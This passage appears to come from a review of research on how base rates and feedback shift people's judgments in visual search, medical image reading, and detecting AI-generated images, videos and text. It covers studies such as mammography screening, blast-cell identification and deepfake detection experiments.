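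A high base rate can lead people to report a target that they haven't found. Airport screeners can do this openly, since they may reject a bag simply because it is too cluttered to clear, which usually leads to a hand search (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). A prize judge who calls a story machine-made without being able to point to any evidence in it may be guessing in a similar way, but the story's author has no equivalent of a hand search to settle the question.

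People may guess less when they don't have to judge each item separately. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments in which participants watched a continuous display and responded whenever they saw a target. They missed more targets when targets were rare, but their false alarms did not change with the target rate. The suggested reason is that people given separate trials can guess that a target is present because most earlier trials had one, while people watching a continuous display have no point at which to make that guess. Scrolling through a feed resembles the continuous task, while judging submissions one by one resembles the task with separate trials.

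### The motor-habit account

The two-threshold account treats a miss as a failure to look at a target or to recognise it. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff proposed instead that many misses were mistaken key presses. A person who has pressed the "absent" key hundreds of times in a row may press it again out of habit and notice the target a moment too late.

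In one experiment, 20 young adults searched for a tool among photographs of toys, clothing, birds, and fruits and vegetables. Targets appeared on 50% of trials in one block, 10% in another and 2% in a third. Half the participants could press a key during the next trial to reverse their last answer.

| | Misses at 50% | Misses at 10% | Misses at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance to correct | 10% | 19% | 31% |
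| Before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| After corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

When targets were rarest, participants who had the correction key fixed nearly two thirds of their misses. Misses made up 94% of all corrections. Participants without the key got no on-screen feedback after missing a rare target, but they slowed down by 161 milliseconds on the next trial, so many of them evidently knew they had made a mistake.

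Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not influence the error rate when people can correct themselves, but their data are too thin to support that. Misses after correction still rose from 4% to 10%, and with ten people in the group, each of whom saw 20 targets in the rarest condition, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect. False-alarm rates were also below 1% in every block, which means few harmless objects looked much like tools. Few items were therefore ambiguous enough for a stricter item criterion to change how people judged them.

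The results at 98% prevalence suggest that habit is not a complete explanation. If repeating an answer makes it automatic, people who say "present" on nearly every trial should start to say it faster, but Wolfe and Van Wert's participants did not. Wolfe and colleagues had also tried giving people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, and miss rates stayed relatively high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the penalties might have led participants to delay the start of their search instead of searching for longer, or might not have slowed them enough to overcome the habit.

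Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe tested the correction key in a 2009 paper, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. In searches of simulated luggage, where objects overlap and are harder to identify, letting people correct their last answer did not remove the prevalence effect. Slips of the hand probably explain many of the misses in quick searches for obvious targets, but far fewer when the target is hard to recognise.

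Fleck and Mitroff did not expect their account to cover radiology, where radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and see fewer than 100 images a day. By the same reasoning, it is unlikely to explain why an editor misses an error in a long machine-written report. It could apply to a moderator who approves hundreds of short items an hour with the same key.

### Radiologists and airport screeners

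Students in a laboratory have little reason to care whether they miss a T. Evans and colleagues tested 14 radiologists at work in a large hospital's breast-screening service, who had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms to the normal workflow under fictitious names. Half showed biopsy-confirmed cancers, including some that the original reader had missed a year or two before the diagnosis. The other half came from women who had stayed cancer-free for at least two years. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last case was added, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session of about three hours, where the prevalence was 50%.

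The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20% versus 27%), but this difference could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs of cancer were visible in every case.

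The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that nothing they reported would affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. That is reasonable, but a false alarm in the clinic also sends a healthy woman for more tests. Radiologists trying to avoid that would have a higher criterion in the clinic than in the laboratory, even if prevalence were the same. The study can't separate this effect from the effect of prevalence, and a better design is hard to imagine. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

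A criterion shift may not fully explain the error rates. They give a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, as one would expect if busy radiologists sometimes stopped looking too early. But with only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, this difference could be chance.

Wolfe and colleagues ran a similar test on newly trained airport screeners, who searched X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the fourth set contained many banned objects and the others contained few. The screeners detected a larger share of the objects in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. The same people did the same task throughout, so this comparison avoids the difference in setting that complicates the mammography study. However, the screeners got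 feedback on whether each answer was right only in the fourth set, which could account for some of the improvement.

Screeners and radiologists also look for many kinds of target at once, and some kinds are much rarer than the overall prevalence suggests. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2013) analysed millions of trials from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Of the 78 items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these on only 27% of occasions, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs compare the ultra-rare items to architectural distortion, a sign of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms.

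A player who has seen an item only once or twice may not know what it looks like, so lower sensitivity could account for part of this gap. In practice the two causes occur together. Someone who checks machine output for all kinds of serious errors may find one in every 25 documents, yet go months without seeing a particular kind, such as a reversed sign in an equation.

### A null result for radiologists

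A well-known 2003 study by David Gur and colleagues seems to contradict all of this. They had radiologists read images in a laboratory at several levels of prevalence and found no significant effect on accuracy. Fleck and Mitroff cite the study as evidence that prevalence does little harm in radiology.

The conclusion depends on how Gur's team measured accuracy. According to Evans and colleagues, the team used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. To draw this curve, researchers ask readers to rate how confident they are that each image shows disease. For each possible confidence level, the researchers then calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate that would result if the reader reported every image rated above that level. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing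 and 1 for perfect discrimination.

A change of criterion moves the reader along the same ROC curve without changing the area under it (AUC). For example, a judge with a *d′* of 1.3 has an AUC of about 0.82 whether the judge reports 34% of targets, as the ideal judge does at a base rate of 20%, or 96%, as the ideal judge does at 80%. Gur's experiment could therefore have involved a large criterion shift that didn't affect the AUC. In 2008, Gur and colleagues reanalysed the same data and reported that the readers' confidence ratings did change with prevalence, in a way consistent with a criterion shift.

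The unchanged AUC is still evidence about the quitting threshold, because a radiologist who stops searching before looking at a tumour will rate that image as healthy, which lowers the AUC. Gur's result suggests that this happened too rarely to measure, perhaps because radiologists spend much longer on each image than students do in a typical search experiment.

### Results across 29 publications

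*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) combined the results of visual search experiments that compared low with medium prevalence. It had usable data for 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Todd Horowitz's 2017 meta-analysis covered 37 comparisons from 13 publications.

The average criterion shift was *g* = −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. Hedges' *g* expresses a difference in standard deviations, so this is a very large effect by the standards of psychology, though it does not mean that *c* itself moved by 1.80. The value is negative because Caruso and colleagues subtracted the criterion at low prevalence from the one at medium prevalence, and people are more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. The shift varied considerably between studies. The result of a new study could be expected to fall between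 −3.50 and −0.10, a wide range but entirely below zero.

The average difference in sensitivity was *g* = 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37. The estimate leans towards slightly better sensitivity at medium prevalence, as expected if people who stop searching early have less evidence to go on, but it is also compatible with no difference.

Caruso and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that might explain why some shifts were larger than others. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, or between medical images and simulated luggage, but larger gaps in prevalence were associated with larger shifts. Each extra percentage point in the gap added about 0.054 to the size of *g*, so the shift should be about 1.2 larger when comparing 50% with 2% prevalence than when comparing 50% with 25%.

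Shifts were also larger, by 0.97, in experiments that gave feedback after each trial than in those that gave none. The confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be very small. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 of these analyses, and about one would be significant by chance alone. The finding is somewhat credible mainly because experiments that directly varied feedback support it. If it is right, laboratory studies with constant feedback overstate the prevalence effect for workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were correct. Feedback at the end of each block made no reliable difference, but all six estimates for it came from a single publication.

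Publication bias probably also inflates the average shift. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, as would happen if journals rejected small studies with weak results. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely cause. They may be right, but they included only peer-reviewed publications, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria had enough data to analyse. Unpublished results could well shrink the average shift, but they would have to be very different from the published ones to cancel it.

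The meta-analysis compared prevalences of 1% to 30% with prevalences of 40% to 60%, and most of its low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%. That range covers a fact-checker whose base rate of serious errors has fallen from 20% to 4%, and a magazine whose share of machine-written submissions has risen from 10% to 50%, but not a further rise to 80% or 90%. Predictions for those higher shares have to rely on a much smaller set of experiments, such as the searches for letters and simulated luggage in which 90% or more of the displays contained a target.

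## How feedback changes the direction of the shift

In the search experiments, people became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reported the opposite shift. Participants saw one item at a time and decided whether it belonged to a category. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue.

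### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students judged 1,000 dots as blue or not blue. Each dot appeared for half a second, in one of 100 shades from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the scale throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% and stayed there. The first group judged each shade much the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group called more of the middle shades blue over the last 200 dots than over the first 200.

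This shift was hard to prevent. It still occurred when the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, and when the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% in a single step. Asking students to judge each shade consistently didn't remove it either, even with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent.

The same thing happened with more complex categories. In one experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As the share of threatening faces fell from 50% to 6%, students judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threatening. In another, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and read 240 short research proposals, which online raters had scored beforehand. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give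 people a plant that causes itching as a remedy for itching. Levari and colleagues call this widening of a category "prevalence-induced concept change".

They also ran the dot experiment in reverse with 22 students, which is the closest of their tests to the spread of machine-made content. As the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call the shades in the middle blue. If people treat "machine-made" as these students treated "blue", they will need more obvious signs to call a picture machine-made as such pictures become common. They would then falsely accuse fewer photographers and miss more machine-made pictures, whereas the prevalence effect predicts the opposite. The share of blue dots stopped at 50%, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when most dots are blue.

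Another difference is that nobody can say whether a purplish-blue dot is really blue, so Levari and colleagues did not calculate *d′* or *c*. Whether a camera or a machine produced a picture usually has a correct answer. The category is vaguer for text that a person wrote and a model polished, and the detectors disagreed most about peer reviews of this kind. If concept change affects judgments of authenticity, it should be easiest to find in such text.

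### The same task with and without feedback

Levari's participants never learned whether an answer was correct, while participants in many search experiments learn this after every trial. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether this difference explains the conflict. They had people judge 600 dots with feedback after every trial and another 600 without it. In each set, 50% of the first 200 dots and 10% of the rest were blue.

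After the share of blue dots fell, the 51 people whose data the team analysed called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Their *d′* hardly changed in either case, so the difference was in the criterion.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 people and a set of shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. People who started without feedback again shifted one way in the first half and the opposite way in the second. People who started with feedback became more reluctant to report the rare shape, and did not shift further once the feedback stopped. They seem to have kept the criterion they learned from the feedback.

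Feedback makes a similar difference when people have to search for the target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to look for a T among Ls when either 80% or 20% of displays contained a T. The 106 participants who got feedback missed a larger share of targets at 20%. Another 98, who got no feedback, showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms at 20% than at 80%. Peltier and Becker's participants, who did get feedback, showed the opposite pattern, with far more false alarms when most displays contained a target. Cox's experiment is especially relevant because few other feedback experiments test prevalences above 50%, but so far it is only a conference abstract that doesn't give the size of either effect.

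### Faces, skin lesions, blood cells and road hazards

With more realistic material, removing feedback has often cancelled the prevalence effect without clearly reversing it. In face matching, people decide whether two photographs show the same person, and the target is a pair that doesn't match, as when a traveller carries someone else's passport. Caruso and colleagues report that Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, found the prevalence effect only when they gave feedback. Without feedback, people shifted slightly the other way.

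That last detail comes from a summary in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), which also shows that results for faces are inconsistent. One other team found that participants who didn't know the base rate shifted towards reporting more mismatches when mismatches were rare. *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) tested mismatch rates of 20%, 50% and 80% and found no significant change in the criterion without feedback.

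There is much more data on skin lesions. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people, many of them medical students, used a phone app to sort images into melanomas and harmless moles. Each block had 80 images, either 50% or 20% of them melanomas. People who got feedback were clearly more reluctant to report a melanoma in the 20% blocks, while without feedback people were about equally reluctant in both.

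Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe found a similar result with blood cells. They asked 25 novices and 21 people with professional experience of blood samples to pick out blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. Blast cells made up 50% of the images at first and 20% later. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast cell when blast cells became less common, though the professionals shifted less. The table gives the criterion without feedback for both kinds of image.

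| Judges without feedback | *c* at 50% | *c* at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, app users | +0.34 | +0.31 |
| Blood cells, novices with no earlier feedback | +0.04 | −0.09 |
| Blood cells, novices after a set with feedback | +0.89 | +0.91 |
| Blood cells, professionals with no earlier feedback | +0.37 | +0.31 |
| Blood cells, professionals after a set with feedback | +0.55 | +0.51 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Four of the five are in the direction of concept change, but the largest is only 0.13. Each row for blood cells covers 9 to 13 people, so a modest shift could have gone undetected. This is much less likely for skin lesions, where the analysis covers 2,080 blocks.

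The blood-cell experiment also included a small test of a rising share of blast cells. Participants who started with feedback finished that set at a prevalence of 20%, then went straight to a set without feedback where, without their being told, the prevalence was 50%. The novices' criterion was +0.83 over the first 60 cells and +0.91 over the last 60, and the professionals' criterion didn't change significantly either. Both groups remained reluctant to call a cell a blast, as they had learned to be when blast cells were rare. Only 24 people did the sets in this order, and they judged just 120 cells at the higher share, so it is unclear how long their reluctance would have lasted.

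Wolfe found that feedback can also leave people more willing to report a target. When people got feedback on a block in which half the images were melanomas, they reported melanomas more readily in the next block, even if that block had no feedback. The effect was small to moderate and showed no sign of fading over hours or days.

Road hazards are a partial exception. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (2024), Song and Benjamin Wolfe reanalysed five experiments from Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe's *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (2022). In each experiment, 16 people watched clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard that called for an immediate response. Hazards usually appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in the other. People reported fewer hazards when hazards were rare, however dangerous the clip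 looked.

Caruso and colleagues say this effect appears only with feedback, but Song and Wolfe also found a much smaller effect without it. Even without feedback, people may have noticed that hazards had become rare, because an imminent crash is easy to recognise.

### Why feedback matters

Lyu and colleagues (2021) suggest that people track their errors when they get feedback, but can track only how often they give each answer when they don't.

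Suppose a judge reports 74% of targets and 26% of non-targets. The table shows what this judge would observe over 100 items if the criterion stayed the same.

| Targets in 100 items | Misses | False alarms | "Target" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 23 | 31 |
| 50 | 13 | 13 | 50 |
| 90 | 23 | 3 | 69 |

When targets become rare, a judge with feedback sees that most errors are false alarms and becomes more reluctant to say "target". A judge without feedback sees only that "target" answers have dropped from 50 to 31, and may conclude that the criterion has become too strict and relax it. When targets become common, the same reasoning makes the judge with feedback more willing to say "target" and the judge without feedback less willing.

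This explains the shift in judgments of the dots well, but not why students still shifted when Levari's team had warned them that blue dots would become less common. Those students had no reason to see the drop in their own "blue" answers as a mistake.

Another explanation is that people judge an item partly by comparing it with others they have seen recently. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, describes range-frequency theory as an influential version of this idea. The theory holds that a judgment depends on where an item lies between the extremes and on how it ranks among the other items. When half the dots come from the blue half of the scale, the 45th of the 100 shades is bluer than 44% of the dots. When only 6% do, the same shade is bluer than 83% of them, so it stands out as one of the bluest.

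Range-frequency theory can explain why warnings and bonuses had so little effect, since people may make these comparisons automatically. It also fits Levari's later finding, described by Albrecht and Spektor, that extending the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position reduced or removed the shift. But the theory doesn't explain why feedback reverses the shift, or why concept change seems to occur when people judge women's body size but not men's.

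The comparison may affect how things look as well as which answer people choose. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people rated how similar colours were without sorting them into categories, and their ratings changed when 90% of the colours came from one category. The paper also found that range-frequency theory and a rival model, in which people keep adjusting a criterion, could both predict the size and timing of the shift in colour judgments, so we can't use those data to choose between them.

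People can also learn the base rate from feedback. Someone who says "no" to most items and keeps hearing that this is correct can infer that targets are rare. If this is why feedback matters, stating the base rate should have a similar effect, and it does. In an earlier experiment with the blood-cell task, Trueblood and a different team told participants the share of blast cells at the start of each block but gave no feedback on individual trials. Novices and experts both showed the prevalence effect. In the later experiment, people who had neither feedback nor a stated share did not show it.

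This seems the best explanation for tasks that have a correct answer, but it doesn't explain why people without feedback sometimes shift in the opposite direction instead of not shifting at all. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that concept change is stronger when there is no clear standard for the category, as with blue dots or unethical proposals. A base rate is little help in deciding what counts as blue. Cox's result doesn't fit this suggestion well, because a T is clearly different from an L, yet people without feedback raised more false alarms when Ts were rare.

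Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories. When one category became rare, the network was biased towards the common one and correctly labelled only 61% of the rare items. They conclude that learning from a sequence of examples is not enough to produce concept change. But the network had learned from correct labels, which makes it more like a person given feedback than like Levari's students, so concept change would have been a more surprising result.

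### What feedback people get about machine output

Most people get very little feedback on whether their judgments of authenticity are right. Readers who take a machine-written article for a human one will usually never find out. If they accuse a human author, they may hear a denial, but an author who did use a machine can deny it too. The Caine Prize judges chose a winner and later learned only that a detector had flagged the story. Wolfe describes a similar imbalance at airports, where screeners can open a suspicious bag on the spot but probably hear nothing about a weapon they missed.

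Fact-checks, corrections and community notes (context that users of some social media platforms add to misleading posts) tell some people that a picture they thought was genuine is fake. They are more likely to deal with a fake that many people believed than with a genuine picture that many people doubted. They therefore report misses more often than false alarms, which should make people more suspicious. They may also make fakes seem more common than they are, because fact-checkers rarely write about ordinary photos.

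It is less clear whether such occasional feedback can shift a criterion. In one of Weatherford's experiments, the criterion still shifted when mismatches were rare, even though participants received feedback only after errors. But they received it after every error, whereas a fact-check may reach someone days after they saw a picture, or never. Lyu's team noted in 2021 that delayed and incomplete feedback still needed testing.

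Feedback about errors varies more from job to job. A programmer who accepts faulty code from a model may see a test fail within minutes, although tests reveal only the faults they cover. Someone who accepts a faulty summary of a long report may not find out unless another person reads the original. If errors are becoming rarer, the programmer is more prone to the prevalence effect. The person checking summaries may instead start to count awkward phrasing as an error, much as the students in Levari's study began to reject ambiguous proposals.

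### What should happen as machine-made content becomes common

The prevalence effect predicts more false alarms on genuine items when people find out which machine-made items they missed, or when they believe that the share of machine-made items is high. An editor who regularly learns that accepted stories came from a machine meets the first condition. Anyone who has read that half of new articles are machine-written may meet the second, though people often ignore a base rate that they have only read about. Training could have the same effect. Wolfe's results suggest that moderators who practise on a set in which half the pictures are AI-made, and see the answers, will be more willing to call pictures AI-made afterwards.

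Concept change predicts that people's idea of what counts as machine-made will narrow. This is most likely when they get no feedback, don't know how common machine output is, and judge by how artificial something seems. Many music listeners are probably in this position, since most of those surveyed thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. As such tracks become more common, these listeners may come to recognise only the crudest ones. The best evidence for this prediction is Levari's experiment with a rising share of blue dots and Cox's finding that people without feedback raised fewer false alarms at high prevalence.

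A judge's criterion may also stay the same. This is most likely when there is a correct answer but nobody reveals it, and when the judge formed a habit while targets were rare, as in the blood-cell experiment. Age may matter too. Ammalainen and Eppinger's *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites earlier work in which some people, particularly older adults, did not show concept change. Even with the same criterion, a judge will miss more machine-made items in total because there are more of them.

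More false alarms seem the most likely result for people who know that machine-made content is common, because telling participants the share of blast cells was enough to produce the prevalence effect. For people who don't know, the experiments suggest little change or a somewhat narrower category. This conclusion is tentative because most of the experiments lowered the share of targets and few raised it above 50%.

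A further complication is that concept change depends on how items look, not on who made them. In Levari's experiments, when the share of blue dots rose, so did the number of dots that looked very blue. AI images can become more common while fewer of them look artificial, because the systems that make them are improving. If obviously artificial pictures become rare, people may start to call slightly odd photographs AI-made. Concept change would then raise false alarms on genuine items, as the prevalence effect would.

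## Judging whether an image, video or text was made by a machine

Most of the evidence on how base rates affect judgment comes from studies in which people judged dots, letters, X-rays or blood cells. Few experiments have varied how often people see machine-made items. The base rate should affect judgments more when people have trouble telling machine-made items from human ones, because they then have more reason to rely on it.

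### How well people can tell

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to identify AI-generated text, images or voices. Ramos concluded from the studies' 34 estimates of accuracy that people do not reliably do better than chance. Accuracy was significantly above 50% in all three estimates for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text.

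The review probably understates how well people detect machine output. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges, as if each had given only one answer. By that method, 63 university lecturers who got about 60% of academic texts right count as no better than chance, however many texts each read. The review's lowest figure, 28%, is the share of machine translations that 20 university instructors recognised, not an accuracy score. Without their false-alarm rate, it is impossible to tell whether they confused human and machine translations or just seldom answered "machine".

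A few studies report results for both kinds of item. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested 192 people on images. One group saw everyday scenes, and the other saw images of subjects such as war, disasters and politics. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government intelligence analysts. The table also includes the lecturers from Ramos's review and the participants in Pavão's study, who judged images chosen to be hard. The last two columns are calculated from each group's average rates.

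| Judges and items | AI items called AI | Genuine items called AI | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 65% | 18% | 1.3 | +0.26 |
| War, disasters, politics | 46% | 16% | 0.9 | +0.55 |
| Analysts, before training | 78% | 36% | 1.1 | −0.20 |
| Lecturers, academic texts | 57% | 36% | 0.5 | +0.09 |
| Hard images | 52% | 44% | 0.2 | +0.05 |

None of these groups was purely guessing, but each called at least 16% of genuine items AI-made. Sensitivity depends on the items as well as the judges. In an image study by Högemann and colleagues that Ramos includes, people recognised 64% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from one model, FLUX.1-dev. A single figure for how well people detect AI images therefore means little unless we know which models made the images.

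People also differ in how readily they call an image AI-made. Li's participants were reluctant to do so, especially when the image showed a war or disaster, while the analysts leaned slightly towards "AI". The analysts may have expected many fakes in a session about detecting them, or they may consider a miss more harmful than a false alarm. Kamali and colleagues describe a harmful miss in December 2025, when Network Rail halted trains because of an AI image of a damaged bridge in Lancaster, delaying 32 services.

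Poor image quality makes both kinds of error more likely. Li's team compressed images by sending them through messaging and social media platforms two to six times. Participants then recognised only 23% of the AI images of wars, disasters and similar subjects, and called 21% of the genuine ones AI-made, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Among everyday scenes, the share of genuine photographs that people called AI-made rose from 18% to 28% after compression.

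People do better with video. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people on deepfakes, videos in which software had swapped or altered a person's face. Their accuracy was 74% on YouTube videos and 78% on home videos recorded with participants' own devices, while the study's 95 automatic detectors averaged 61% and 54%. People mostly erred by accepting deepfakes as real, while the detectors mostly erred by flagging real videos as fake. In this test, relying on an average detector instead of a person would have led to more real videos being labeled fake. The results may not carry over to scenes generated entirely by a model, because the deepfakes were altered versions of existing footage.

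In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2025), 785 people rated how likely posts were to be AI-generated. Their average *d′* was 1.64, at which an unbiased judge gets 79% of items right when half are AI-generated. The paper calls this slightly better than random guessing, which understates it. Sensitivity was much higher for social media posts with both text and visuals (2.83) than for posts with text alone (0.87). Participants often recognised AI posts because the picture did not match the words, and better systems could remove that clue. As in most of the image tests, participants leaned towards answering "human-made".

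Shen's participants also cited apparent falsehood as a leading reason for classing a news item as AI-generated. This is an unreliable clue, because both people and machines write true and false stories. These readers may therefore mistake a reporter's surprising but accurate story for AI output, or take a dull, accurate AI article for human work.

### A direct test with deepfakes

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) ran the clearest experiment on how the share of machine-made items affects these judgments, reported in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*. They recruited Americans online and showed them 100 silent clips, each of one person's face and up to 12 seconds long. Participants said whether each clip was real or fake, with no time limit, and learned after every answer whether it was correct. Deepfakes made up half the clips for one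 group and 20% for another.

| | 50% deepfakes | 20% deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 73.3% | 54.8% |
| False alarms | 28.1% | 16% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.01 | +0.48 |
| Ideal criterion | 0 | +1.1 to +1.2 |

People who saw fewer deepfakes were about as good at telling them from real clips, and the small difference in sensitivity could easily be chance. But they required more evidence before calling a clip fake, a very large difference in criterion (1.66 standard deviations). This is the prevalence effect, found here in the kind of judgment that viewers of online video have to make.

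The range for the ideal criterion reflects the two values of *d′*. When 20% of the clips were deepfakes, participants' criterion was less than half as far from neutral as the ideal one, which would have given the most correct answers. They got about 78% right, compared with about 83% under the ideal criterion and 80% for answering "real" every time. So even with constant feedback, participants kept suspecting real clips more often than accuracy alone could justify. That may have been sensible if they thought missing a deepfake was worse than doubting a real clip.

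With a lower share of deepfakes, participants were less likely to mistake a real clip for a deepfake, and the false-alarm rate fell from 28% to 16%. But their flags were also less likely to be correct. In 100 clips with 20 deepfakes, the average participant would correctly flag 11 deepfakes and wrongly flag 13 real clips, so fewer than half of the flags would be correct. With 50 deepfakes, 72% of the flags would be correct.

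The experiment used deepfakes from a collection released in 2019, and the researchers removed the most obvious and the most convincing ones. Current fakes are often more convincing, which would lower *d′* and make the base rate more important. Every session began with five example deepfakes, which may have made participants in the 20% group expect more of them. The paper reports 180 participants in each condition, but its statistical tests imply about 90. Even with 90, chance is an unlikely explanation for such a large difference.

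Josephs and colleagues lowered the share of fakes instead of raising it, which is a bigger problem for predicting the effects of spreading AI content. If people moved their criterion equally far the opposite way when 80% of clips were deepfakes, they would call about 45% of real clips fake. This extrapolation may be too high, because in Peltier and Becker's letter searches the shift at high prevalence was somewhat smaller than the shift at low prevalence. The two groups in the deepfake experiment were different people, so it doesn't show how someone adjusts as the share changes. Viewers outside a laboratory also rarely get feedback, and without it the prevalence effect often disappears.

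Josephs and colleagues also tested heavily compressed video, with deepfakes again making up half of the clips. The false-alarm rate rose from 28% to 40%, while the hit rate fell to 66%. These rates give a *d′* of about 0.65, half the original value. (The paper's appendix lists 4.57 for this condition, which must be a mistake.) Compression had a similar effect on the everyday photographs in Li's study. A rising base rate of deepfakes may therefore increase false alarms most for genuine footage of poor quality, because viewers have less evidence to weigh against their expectations.

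### After watching AI videos or reading false headlines

Watching AI-generated videos may make people more suspicious of human-made videos they see later. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 people in *Seeing Is Not Believing*. One group first watched videos that were clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while a control group watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched only human-made videos. The group that had seen AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic and less confidence in its own judgments.

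This result is in the direction the prevalence effect would suggest. The disclosure worked somewhat like feedback, because it told people that everything they had just seen came from a machine. In Wolfe's experiment with skin lesions, people who got feedback on a block with many melanomas likewise remained more willing to report one in the next block. But concept change could also produce this result. AI videos were common in the first phase and absent from the second, so people may have widened their idea of what looks artificial.

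The AI videos may also have taught people how realistic such videos now are, which would give them good reason to doubt an ordinary-looking clip even if they did not expect AI videos to be common. Lower confidence fits this explanation well. An experiment could separate this effect from that of frequency by showing everyone the same AI videos and varying only how many human-made ones appeared among them. Wolf's second phase contained no AI videos, so it cannot show whether the extra doubt would have helped people catch any.

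*Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged whether news headlines were accurate, rather than whether a machine had made them. The 2,735 American participants were split into groups that saw 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% false headlines. People who saw a larger share of false headlines trusted the news less afterwards. They were no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but became more overconfident in their ability to do so.

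The two versions of this paper differ on whether people also became more likely to call a headline false. The 2023 preprint reported a general tendency to mistake true news for false news, which grew stronger as the share of false headlines rose. The version published in 2024, whose abstract the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care reprinted in 2025, reports no effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were. Both versions describe two experiments with the same total number of participants, so the change probably came from a different analysis, not new data. Any increase in people's tendency to call headlines false was probably small.

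The shift may have been small partly because each participant rated only about 18 headlines. About 3 of these were false in the group with the fewest false headlines, and about 15 were false in the group with the most. People in search experiments often judge hundreds of items, so they have more time to notice how common the targets are and adjust. Trust in the news may change faster because it is a general impression, whereas a person rating a headline can also consider its content.

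People's usual bias seems to differ between judging truth and judging authenticity, so findings about truth should not be treated as findings about authenticity. Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles on news judgments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People were good at telling true news from false, but slightly better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (a difference of 0.32 standard deviations). They therefore leaned towards doubt, whereas people in the studies by Li, Shen and Postiglione leaned towards accepting items as genuine.

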